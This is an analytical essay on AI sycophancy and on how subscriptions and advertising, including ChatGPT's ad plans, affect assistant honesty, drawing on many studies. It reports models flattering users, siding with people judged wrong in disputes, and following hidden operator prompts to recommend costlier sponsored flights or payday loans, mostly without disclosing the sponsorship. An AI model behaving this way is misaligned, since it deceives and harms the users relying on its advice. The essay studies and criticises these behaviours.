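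Tone could also explain the low ratings. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed how warmly the assistant spoke as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its coldness rather than its disagreement. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at MIT whose researchers distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is praise and reassurance. If people mostly want praise and reassurance, a company could sell them a kind assistant that still tells them the truth, but if they also want answers that favour their beliefs over the facts, the company will have to disappoint or mislead them.

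Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their assistant gave the most useful advice.

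This result may not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, because the two studies compared different things. Ibrahim and colleagues used a model that tends to be affirming by default, so they made their neutral assistant by running its replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language. People were therefore choosing between flattery and less flattery than usual. They were also discussing their own lives rather than a tax bill. The result is still a reason for caution about surveys, because people in the same research project had said they cared less about validation when it came from an AI system.

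Tastes also vary. Over 45% of the participants preferred the neutral or the challenging assistant. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and a waste of time, while some who were isolated or coping with trauma sought affirmation. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, which probably over-represents people with strong feelings about it, so the posts are better evidence that both groups exist than of their size.

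### Do people learn to prefer honesty?

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study offers little support for defending demand on the grounds that first impressions are unreliable and people will tire of flattery. The researchers assigned 1,364 people either to one of the three assistants or to a group that used none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about personal matters. People with the affirming assistant felt increasingly understood by it, and throughout the study they rated their conversations as more helpful than the other assistants' users did.

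They also reported being less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral assistant's users were, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow, but someone choosing between assistants after a few messages has no way to take it into account. The study is weaker evidence about repeat use, because participants received a bonus for finishing every session, so even those who disliked their assistant had a reason to stay.

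Users are better at noticing flattery on subjects they already understand. One person in Noshin and colleagues' study, who was using ChatGPT to plan a business, deliberately proposed some bad ideas and found that it supported them all. This test requires knowing which ideas are bad.

People may reward flattery even when they recognise it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier research in which computer-generated flattery improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer even when they could tell that it was insincere or inaccurate. So a warning label on a sycophantic assistant might not put many people off. Ibrahim and colleagues would like researchers to test such warnings, but they doubt that letting users choose an assistant's style will solve the problem.

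### What ratings record

Companies also learn about demand from the ratings they use in training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three datasets in which people had compared replies from language models. An automated grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

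| Collection | Who compared the replies | Overall difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers choosing the more helpful reply | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting on an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

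The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. This counts against the idea that people taught models to flatter by rewarding flattery everywhere. But the last column shows that when users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, voters in Chatbot Arena clearly favoured the reply that agreed with it. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while the paid workers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

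Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way each project asked the question may explain some of this. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for the reply they like, whereas someone in a study of values may think harder about what a good reply would be. Of the three, the Arena vote most resembles a customer's choice. So a company that wanted to follow demand would have to decide whether to ask people as customers or as judges, and on the hardest questions the two approaches might produce opposite answers.

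### What would people pay for accuracy?

Ratings are free to give, so what people pay should be better evidence of how much they care. Most research on payment, however, asks about hypothetical purchases. In *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health* (2025), Wang, Min and colleagues asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical health chatbots, or neither. The chatbots differed in monthly fee and in features such as accuracy and clarity, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much the women would pay for each feature.

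The women would have paid an extra 9.9 yuan a month, about $1.40, for a chatbot that was always right instead of right 60% of the time. They put a similar value on very clear wording (9.6 yuan) and very practical information (11.5 yuan). They would have paid 5.9 yuan to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, and only slightly more, 6.7 yuan, to raise it from 60% to 90%. These amounts also depend on what the women could afford.

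*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a systematic review of similar experiments, found that people were willing to pay $0.08 to $0.26 for each additional percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. So people seem to place some value on accuracy. But the researchers in these experiments told participants how accurate each product was. Someone choosing an assistant in real life usually sees no such figure and has to judge by how the conversations feel. They could end up paying for an assistant that agrees with them, even if they want an accurate one.

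A chatbot can be accurate without being candid. It could answer every medical question correctly and never mention that the user's plan is a bad one. Nobody appears to have published data on what people actually pay for an assistant that tells them unwelcome things.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes a planned trial that would come close to answering this question. In it, 800 Americans will answer multiple-choice questions and then see an AI answer that may be right or wrong, and may agree or disagree with theirs. Some will rate the AI's answer before they learn the truth and some afterwards. If people reward agreement only before they know the truth, they probably want accuracy and mistake agreement for it, but if they still reward it afterwards, they want agreement. The trial will also measure how much participants would pay for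 an AI that fits their ratings. The registration was last updated in May 2026 and contains no results.

### Honesty that lasts as long as demand

Even if it turns out that most people want honest assistants enough to keep companies honest, there would still be a problem with relying on this demand. The studies do not discuss the problem, so what follows is an inference from them.

A weather forecaster who announced whatever kept people watching would nearly always be accurate, because viewers like accurate forecasts. But on the eve of a big public holiday, when they would much rather hear that it will be sunny, he would tell them that it will. Despite his good record, viewers could not rely on him when they most wanted good news, which may be when a true forecast would be most useful. If the holiday happened to be sunny, his forecast would be correct only by luck.

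An assistant whose honesty depends on demand would have the same weakness, because it would be honest only on the subjects, and with the users, where honesty is popular. Votes in Chatbot Arena suggest that it might fail when someone is wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is when people there most favoured agreement. So even if the public doesn't change its mind, strong general demand for honesty can still leave out the cases where someone badly needs to hear that they are wrong.

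The products themselves can also change demand. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. People who get used to an assistant that has information about them and agrees with them may come to expect this, but no study has followed users long enough to tell.

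One could reply that every safeguard depends on someone's support. A parliament can repeal a law, a profession can relax its code, and OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec. Customers' demand for honesty might even be the more durable protection, since a few executives can change a company's policy, but millions of customers would have to change their minds for demand to collapse.

This is right about what keeps a rule in force, but what makes a rule correct is a separate matter. Laws against child labour survive because enough people support them. If the public stopped supporting them, child labour would still be wrong, and its remaining opponents could say that everyone else was mistaken. Someone who thinks assistants should be honest only because customers want it could not say the same if customers came to prefer flattery. On that view, flattery would then be the right thing to sell them.

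Safeguards also differ in how easily they fail. A parliament normally has to debate and vote before it repeals a law, which gives opponents some warning. A company can weaken an assistant's honesty by accident, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. It also matters when people are asked what they want. Most patients, including those who dread hearing their own bad news, want doctors in general to give bad news truthfully. People can act on that wish when they make a rule in advance, but a rating they give just after hearing bad news reflects their dread instead.

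Someone who favours letting consumer demand decide could use this last point to argue that companies could sell assistants with a firm commitment to candour. People could choose one while they are calm, much as some people ask a friend to stop them from texting an ex. That would be a better market than one that responds to every click, but it would work only if customers could check that the company kept its promise, and if enough of them stayed after the assistant told them something they did not want to hear.

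Askell and colleagues' version is harder to undermine than one based on sales, because it appeals to what people value on reflection. To decide that honesty is worthless, people would need accurate information about what they would lose without it, so they would have to rely on honest sources to decide. They might reasonably do without honesty in some places, such as a game or a surprise party, but it is hard to see how they could reject it altogether. The weakness of this version is that companies have no record of what people value on reflection, as they do of what people buy. A company has to estimate what its users would think if they knew more, and if it does so without evidence, it can attribute to those users whatever values suit its business.

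## What happens to honesty when advertisers or higher prices pay for it?

Users who want an honest assistant may not get one if someone else is paying for it. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 to help fund its cheaper plans, while Anthropic has said it will keep advertisements out of Claude. Both companies also sell subscriptions, so what an assistant does for users can depend on what they pay as well as what advertisers pay.

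### Who sees the advertisements

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would carry advertisements, and presented this as a way to bring powerful AI to more people. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists which versions of ChatGPT carry them. Go, the cheapest paid version, costs $8 a month.

| Plan | Advertisements | How a user can avoid them |
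|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes | Accept fewer messages a day, or buy Plus or Pro |
| Go | Yes | Buy Plus or Pro |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise, Education | No | – |

Only logged-in adults see the advertisements, which are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past responses to advertisements, so someone looking for recipes might see one for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an advertisement but do not see conversations. By August the scheme had reached Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that by the end of that month the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

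OpenAI has loosened its rules on sensitive topics since the launch. In February it kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March, and that OpenAI no longer blocked advertisements by default where people seek medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI's help pages now list the sensitive topics as personal health, mental health and politics. The rules ban all political advertising but let some health and financial companies advertise. Under these rules, a question about the user's own chest pain should bring no advertisements, but a general question about vitamins might.

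OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, says that the company considers the content and context of a conversation. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* expresses doubt that a language model can reliably identify the sensitive conversations among billions of personal questions. Someone who asks how debt collectors work may be writing an essay or may be afraid of a debt collector.

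In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. They had studied this with Ro Encarnación, using 91 simulated accounts that represented people of different incomes and racial groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 would cut the odds by nearly two-thirds if the relationship holds across the whole range.

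The researchers found no significant effect of race, though their sample was too small to rule one out. They could not explain why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the accounts' conversations may have covered different topics. Among real users, richer people can also more easily afford a plan without advertisements, which would widen the gap.

### Can anyone check answer independence?

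OpenAI promises free users and subscribers alike that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle that it calls answer independence. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, provide a definition of commercial influence that makes the promise more precise. They define it as the difference

P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*).

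Here *x* is a product, *u* is what the user prefers and *c* is the conversation. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product when a commercial intervention *π* changes how it produces answers, and the second is the probability without that intervention. If a sponsorship deal raises a hotel's chance of being recommended from 10% to 25%, the influence is 15 percentage points. Answer independence implies that this difference is zero for advertising.

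The simulated accounts received advertisements that were clearly separate from the answers. This is good evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise about labels, but it doesn't show that the answers are independent of advertisers, since even a newspaper that labels every advertisement can drop a story about its biggest advertiser.

An outsider could test for advertisers' influence by asking ChatGPT the same questions on a free plan with advertisements and on an ad-free plan. If the free answers consistently favoured advertisers, that would be evidence of influence, although the plans may also differ in other ways. But if advertising had affected the training of a model that all the plans share, the test would miss it because the answers would match. Subscribers would then still get answers influenced by advertising, even though they had paid to remove the advertisements. NYU Stern points out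 that users cannot audit the answers without access to the training.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise, and the company has commercial reasons to keep it, since a scandal could drive users away. In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is mildly reassuring about how users feel, but a bias that nobody noticed would not affect those measures either.

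### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rejects both sponsored answers and labelled advertisements beside ordinary answers. In its example, a user mentions that he is sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would go through likely causes such as stress and habits, while one that depended on advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell him. Separate advertisements would still give the company a reason to prolong conversations, even though the most useful ones may be short. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

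Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to spread once a company includes it in its revenue targets. OpenAI's changes to its rules on health and finance fit that prediction, although OpenAI may also have made them because it got better at identifying sensitive conversations.

Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and acknowledges that this choice has drawbacks. It says it will keep improving the smaller models behind its free service and may offer cheaper plans. Its claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" goes too far, because subscriptions reward whatever makes people renew, which may include flattery, and business customers have aims of their own. Refusing advertisements removes one conflict of interest but not these. Anthropic also leaves itself room to reconsider, and promises only to be open about its reasons.

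### When an operator asks for a sponsored answer

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the company running them wants to favour a sponsor. They gave 23 language models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt suggesting that they prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The results show how models respond to such a prompt, but they do not show that ChatGPT favours its advertisers, because OpenAI says that it keeps advertising out of the answers.

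In the first experiment, models chose which of two flights to recommend to a customer. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These are no longer the leading models, and their successors may behave differently.

Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

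log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ.

The prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights are *c*ₙ and *c*ₛ, the customer's wealth is *w*, and the company's commission rate is *r*. The term *α* measures how readily the model recommends the sponsored flight regardless of the cost to the customer or the commission, *β* measures how much it responds to that cost, and *γ* measures how much it responds to the commission. An extra $600 is 0.3% of the wealth of a customer with $200,000, but more than the entire wealth of one with $400. Most models responded to the customer's interests, and less consistently to the commission. But many already recommended the sponsored flight so readily that a larger commission could hardly make them recommend it more.

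This helps explain why richer customers got worse advice. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Even when a customer could not afford either flight, the models recommended the more expensive one in 31.5% of trials on average.

In another experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any of the models' replies. However, GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of the replies that raised the sponsored flight, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not disclose it in 98%. A customer can therefore receive accurate facts and still mistakenly believe that the advice is disinterested.

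*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The main finding held up. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. Rates ranged from 17% for one small model to 81% for another.

The replication also showed how easily a grading error can distort such measurements. At first, the program that graded the replies had access to the models' hidden reasoning, and it counted the word "sponsoring" there as evidence that the customer had been told of the sponsorship. This error put the rate of concealment at 3%, when the original study had suggested about 96% for the same measure.

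Maier and colleagues then had the customer ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% among the downloadable models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. This is encouraging because the request is short and needs no technical skill. But the customer has to suspect that she needs to make it, and people usually ask for help because they trust the helper.

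A table is also less useful when every sponsor is a bad choice. In another test, the system prompt instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and the user described financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on keywords, so it could include replies that mentioned a lender only to warn against it, but a check of 30 replies suggested this was rare.

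So whether a model answers independently of sponsors depends heavily on what the company tells it to do. A single suggestion in the system prompt, which ordinary users cannot see, made many of these models favour a sponsor.

### Why a limit on advertising could help users

Ji and colleagues model a company that chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising. Quality costs money to produce, and advertising makes the service less useful, for instance by steering recommendations or making users unwilling to share information. But a better service makes the advertising more valuable. The model is theoretical, and the company in it has no competitors.

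Each consumer has a value *θ* between 0 and 1, which measures her willingness to pay for a better service. The company cannot observe *θ*, so if it offers a good cheap plan, some customers who would have bought an expensive one will switch. Ji and colleagues account for this lost revenue with the "virtual value".

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*),

where *F*(*θ*) is the share of consumers at or below *θ* and *f* is the density of consumers at that point. Without advertising, the company provides nothing useful to anyone whose virtual value is negative. If consumers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *v*(*θ*) = 2*θ* − 1, and the bottom half get nothing.

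Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of these people, but it leaves other users worse off. Suppose an ad-free plan is worth $30 a month to a subscriber, and a middle plan is worth $18 to her and costs $10. She would gain $8 from the middle plan, so the company can charge at most $22 for the ad-free plan before she switches. If advertising makes the middle plan worth only $13 to her, she would gain $3 from it, and the company can charge $27 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that some people on fully ad-supported plans gain, while those on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans lose. A real company can't raise its prices as much if subscribers can leave for a rival.

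Because advertising both pays for quality and reduces it, consumers as a group can do best under a moderate limit. A much simpler example than the paper's shows why. Let *a* be the amount of advertising, from 0 to 1. If it pays for 10*a* units of quality but spoils a share *a* of them, users receive 10*a*(1 − *a*) useful units. That is 2.5 units when *a* is one half and 1.6 when it is 0.2 or 0.8. Users receive nothing useful at either extreme, because a ban would leave the service with no funding and unlimited advertising would spoil all of it. The best limit in practice depends on costs and on how harmful the advertising is, which nobody has measured well.

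The model treats every loss of usefulness as a drop in effective quality, which enough extra quality can make up for. It treats an answer that is a fifth less useful the same way whether the company spent less on computation or the answer favours a sponsor. It seems right that extra quality can make up for less computation, but doubtful that it can make up for favouring a sponsor.

### Effort and sincerity

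A company can properly charge more for extra effort, such as a larger model, longer reasoning or access to better sources, because these cost money to provide. A free user who gets a quick, shallow answer is in much the same position as someone who can afford a lawyer for only an hour. Both get less help, but nobody has deceived them if they know roughly what they are getting.

An assistant is sincere, as the word is used here, if its developer has built it to leave users with beliefs that the evidence supports, including an accurate idea of how much each answer has been checked. Such an assistant can still be wrong. An assistant can also be insincere without stating anything false, as the flight-booking models were when they left out the sponsorship.

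A company can sell sincerity as an extra only if its cheaper plan lacks it. The assistant on the cheaper plan must then sometimes leave users with beliefs that the evidence does not support, because correcting them would be unprofitable. The company also has to keep quiet about this, since users would trust the answers less if they knew. A company that reserves sincerity for people who pay more is therefore willing to mislead everyone else. This argument is an inference from what such a plan would have to contain, and none of the work on AI advertising sets it out.

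One objection is that leaving something out is not misleading, but it can be. Suppose only the paid version points out the flaws in a business plan. If the free version never looks for flaws and says so, it is only doing less work. But if it finds a fatal flaw and says only that the marketing section reads well, the user will probably take its silence about the flaw as approval of the plan.

A cheaper model may give way to a user's mistaken belief simply because it is less capable, so it can also be hard to tell from outside whether a model lacks effort or sincerity. One useful test is whether the company could tell free users plainly what they are missing. It could say on its pricing page that they get a smaller model that makes more mistakes, but saying that they get more agreement than the evidence warrants would ruin the product.

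Having a model reason before it answers does not guarantee honest advice either. When Wu and colleagues did this, the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (margin of error 10.4). For poor customers it fell by 9.0 points, but the margin of error was larger than the fall. A well-off customer who pays for longer reasoning may therefore get more sponsored recommendations.

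A person who buys sincerity from such a company also gets less than she might hope. She knows that the company misleads people when that is more profitable. Her fees are now higher than what an advertiser would pay for her attention, but an advertiser could one day offer more.

All this matters most if companies owe every user honesty, and there is a good case that they do, even to people who pay nothing. A company that offers an assistant as a source of answers invites people to rely on it, and profits from that reliance when it sells advertisements beside the answers. OpenAI has gone further by explicitly promising its free users independent answers. Charging them extra for honesty would then be wrong for the same reason as charging to rescue a drowning child, because the help is already owed.

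### Anderson, Sandel and Satz on paying for advice

Anderson's account of the professions partly supports the distinction, because professional standards do not vary with the fee. Advertising money puts the same kind of pressure on those standards as an employer's rewards for profitable treatments. But Anderson also objects to giving inferior care to patients who can't pay. A shallow answer about a dangerous combination of medicines could be inferior care in this sense, even if it is sincere. So her view would not allow every difference in effort that a company might find profitable.

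Sandel's corruption objection applies even to labelled advertisements that don't change the answer, because it concerns the conversation's purpose. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it compares Claude to a notebook or a clean chalkboard, where nobody expects to find an advertisement. This argument is more convincing for some conversations than for others. An advertisement for an enchilada kit below advice on a potluck dinner does no obvious damage, but one for a dating service below a description of a failing marriage would use something said in confidence as a sales lead. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point, since it excludes advertisements from some topics, though it doesn't name marriage among them.

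A defender of advertising can answer that free users have agreed to these terms and can refuse them. That answers the fairness objection reasonably well, because users who refuse get fewer messages but don't have to pay. It doesn't answer Sandel's objection, since people can agree to degrade something. But Sandel needs to say why the company, or a legislature, should protect the purpose of a conversation against the wishes of the person having it. No convincing reason comes to mind when that person is an adult asking about recipes.

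Satz's four parameters separate the cases more sharply. A labelled advertisement for groceries raises little concern on any of them, even if poorer people see more of these advertisements. A slanted answer raises the problem of weak agency, because the user cannot know what she is getting. The payday-loan test also involves vulnerability and the risk of serious harm. If answers ever stopped being independent of advertising, the pattern that Friedler and colleagues found would become much more worrying, because poorer users might then receive more biased advice as well as more advertisements.

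Satz would probably let people pay for extra effort above a guaranteed minimum. That minimum should include sincerity and enough effort to make answers reasonably safe when a mistake could do serious harm.

### What does an ad-free plan express?

If advertisements do not affect answers, an ad-free plan only removes a distraction, and buying one is no more troubling than paying to watch a film without commercial breaks. Plus and Pro also have other features, so it is hard to tell why someone subscribed.

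But some people may buy an ad-free plan because they do not trust the free answers. The company then earns money from a suspicion it has promised is groundless. Even if it does nothing to encourage that suspicion, it has less reason to pay to disprove it, for example by letting outside auditors examine its training. The model by Ji and colleagues suggests a similar incentive, because the company can charge more for the ad-free plan when the alternatives are worse.

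Layman distinguishes between symbols and stances. Labeling a plan "ad-free" does not express contempt for people on the other plans, even if some of them may feel that it does. A company that sold "answers you can trust" as a premium feature would take a different stance, because it would be treating the truth as something that free users can do without. Even if the company sold both plans at the same price and with identical models, it would be conceding only with the second that it is willing to let free users be misled.

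### Access, labels and falling costs

OpenAI's main reply, which deserves weight, is that advertising gives more people access. People without an assistant don't benefit from subscribers having an honest one. A student who can't afford $8 a month may learn a great deal from a free plan and hardly notice the advertisements. The model by Ji and colleagues supports the claim that advertising can fund service for people who would otherwise have none, but not the claim that everyone benefits. OpenAI also lets free users choose between seeing advertisements and having fewer messages.

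The reply justifies advertisements beside an answer but not letting advertisers influence the answer. If a free assistant steers a student towards a sponsor's course when a cheaper one would suit him better, it is selling to him. He might still be better off with the assistant than without it, since its other answers could all be right. But he could not tell which answers to discount, and the company could have given him the good ones without the steering.

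Another reply is that labels protect users, and they do keep people from mistaking a paid placement for advice. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes an experiment in which 179 people struggled to detect advertisements embedded in a chatbot's answers. Qiu and Mei note that people can find such answers at least as helpful as ones without advertising. In May 2026, the main assistants with advertising still kept it visibly separate from their answers, which is a real safeguard.

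Labels work less well on subtler kinds of influence. Qiu and Mei distinguish mentioning a product from framing a whole category favourably, steering what users do next, and shaping their preferences over time. A company can label a hotel's advertisement, but there is no obvious place for a label on an answer that never mentions staying at home. Ji and colleagues also cite an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement made people trust the AI less, even when they had asked for that product. Companies therefore have some reason to make labels easy to miss. Some legislators want stricter limits than labels.

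Finally, the cost of a given level of capability is falling fast. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running models with similar benchmark scores has fallen sharply. If this continues, companies may soon be able to afford to give everyone the effort that only subscribers get today, and the gap between plans will matter less for ordinary questions.

Cheaper computation may not make advertising disappear. Ji and colleagues find that it can lead a company to show fewer advertisements and still earn more from them, because a better assistant makes each one more valuable. Companies also keep building more expensive models, so subscribers may continue to get a better assistant than free users, even as the free plan improves.

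The financial excuse for an insincere free plan was never strong, and falling costs weaken it further. Training and testing a candid model costs money, but the company pays most of that once, however many people use it. After that, a candid answer costs about as much to produce as a flattering one of the same length. By being sincere with free users, the company gives up only the money it could have made by misleading them.

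## Should moral guidance follow what the customer wants?

Clergy, therapists and hospital ethics consultants are all paid to give guidance, and few people think their advice is worse for it. So payment alone can't be the problem with selling moral guidance. The problem arises, as it would with a diagnosis, when the money buys the verdict rather than the adviser's time. If a woman could pay her therapist to conclude that her husband started a quarrel, she couldn't learn from that conclusion whether he did.

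People can buy a favorable verdict even if nobody has agreed to sell them one. Suppose a drug company pays ethics consultants the same fee whether or not they approve a trial, but rehires only those who approve. After a few years, all its consultants will be people who tend to approve trials. Subscriptions can work the same way. If users cancel when an assistant tells them they behaved badly, and the company trains its next model to reduce cancellations, the users have together bought more favorable verdicts, even though none of them asked for this.

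Therapists also lose clients by being frank, so the difference between them and AI companies is partly one of degree. But a therapist is bound by a professional code and can only guess which remarks drive clients away, while an AI company can measure this across millions of conversations.

Payment can distort moral advice even if, as a sceptic might say, a moral verdict cannot be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still tell whether an adviser considered what each person did, what they had promised and how it looked from the other side. An adviser who leaves these things out because the client would rather not hear them has done the job badly on almost any view of morality.

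### Wants and reasons

Anderson describes five market norms, and the one that suits moral guidance least is that sellers satisfy customers' wants without asking for their reasons. A man who wants help telling his brother that he won't come to the wedding may first need to be asked why. He may have excellent reasons, or he may just have been angry for a few days. An assistant that only serves wants will write the message, probably well, without finding out which is true.

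An adviser does not have to question everything a customer wants. A woman who has spent a year deciding to leave her job and asks for help with her resignation letter doesn't need an assistant to question her decision. Anderson's norm is a problem only when an adviser may not question a want because doing so would displease the customer.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often Claude is sycophantic when people ask it for guidance. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

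Claude was also sycophantic more often when users argued with it, in 18% of conversations with pushback compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic is less able to stay neutral when it has only one side of the story and the user objects. The objections may not have caused the sycophancy, since people may argue more about problems that Claude handles badly anyway. But we would expect this pattern if an assistant had learned to treat displeasure as a sign that its answer was wrong.

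Anthropic then built practice scenarios from the ways people push back, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the responses against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. In relationship guidance, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, because other things changed between the models. But a company that sells subscriptions did train its model to resist what its customers were pressing for, so commercial pressure alone does not determine whether moral guidance follows what the customer wants.

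Demand still influenced which problem Anthropic tackled first. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so sycophantic relationship advice accounted for about 3% of the total. Spirituality made up less than 5%, according to the Indian news site ThePrint, so sycophantic spiritual guidance accounted for less than 2%, even though the rate of sycophancy was higher. In these conversations, Claude sometimes played a fortune teller and gave users the predictions they hoped for. Working on the most common failure first is sensible, and a flattering tarot reading is often just entertainment, but it is less harmless when someone uses it to decide whether to marry.

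### What flattery does to a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when people take their conflicts to a flattering assistant. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

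Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, people imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One of the two also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether people believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of live chat. The flattering assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

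The table shows how the average ratings of people who received endorsement differed from those of people who received criticism.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
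| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair meant that participants agreed they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither the warmth of the reply nor its supposed author had a significant effect on these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI.

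People rated the flattering replies higher in quality, and in both the live chat and the experiment on tone, their stated likelihood of using the same model again for similar questions was 13% higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for extra flattery in their decision tasks, but a task like estimating a tax poses little threat to people's pride.

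The comparison with a critical assistant probably makes flattery look more popular and more harmful than a comparison with a balanced adviser would. For the live chat in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would go back to an adviser like that. The experiments had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. So some of the gap in willingness to apologise may come from the criticism.

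It is also unclear who ought to have apologised in the live chat, because nobody had judged those real disputes as Reddit voters had judged the imagined ones. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case it was the critical assistant that misled them. The finding least affected by this uncertainty is that the flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which is a fault in advice about a quarrel whoever is right.

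### An adviser with no motives of its own

Participants often described the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People may believe this more readily of a machine, since it has no career or reputation to protect.

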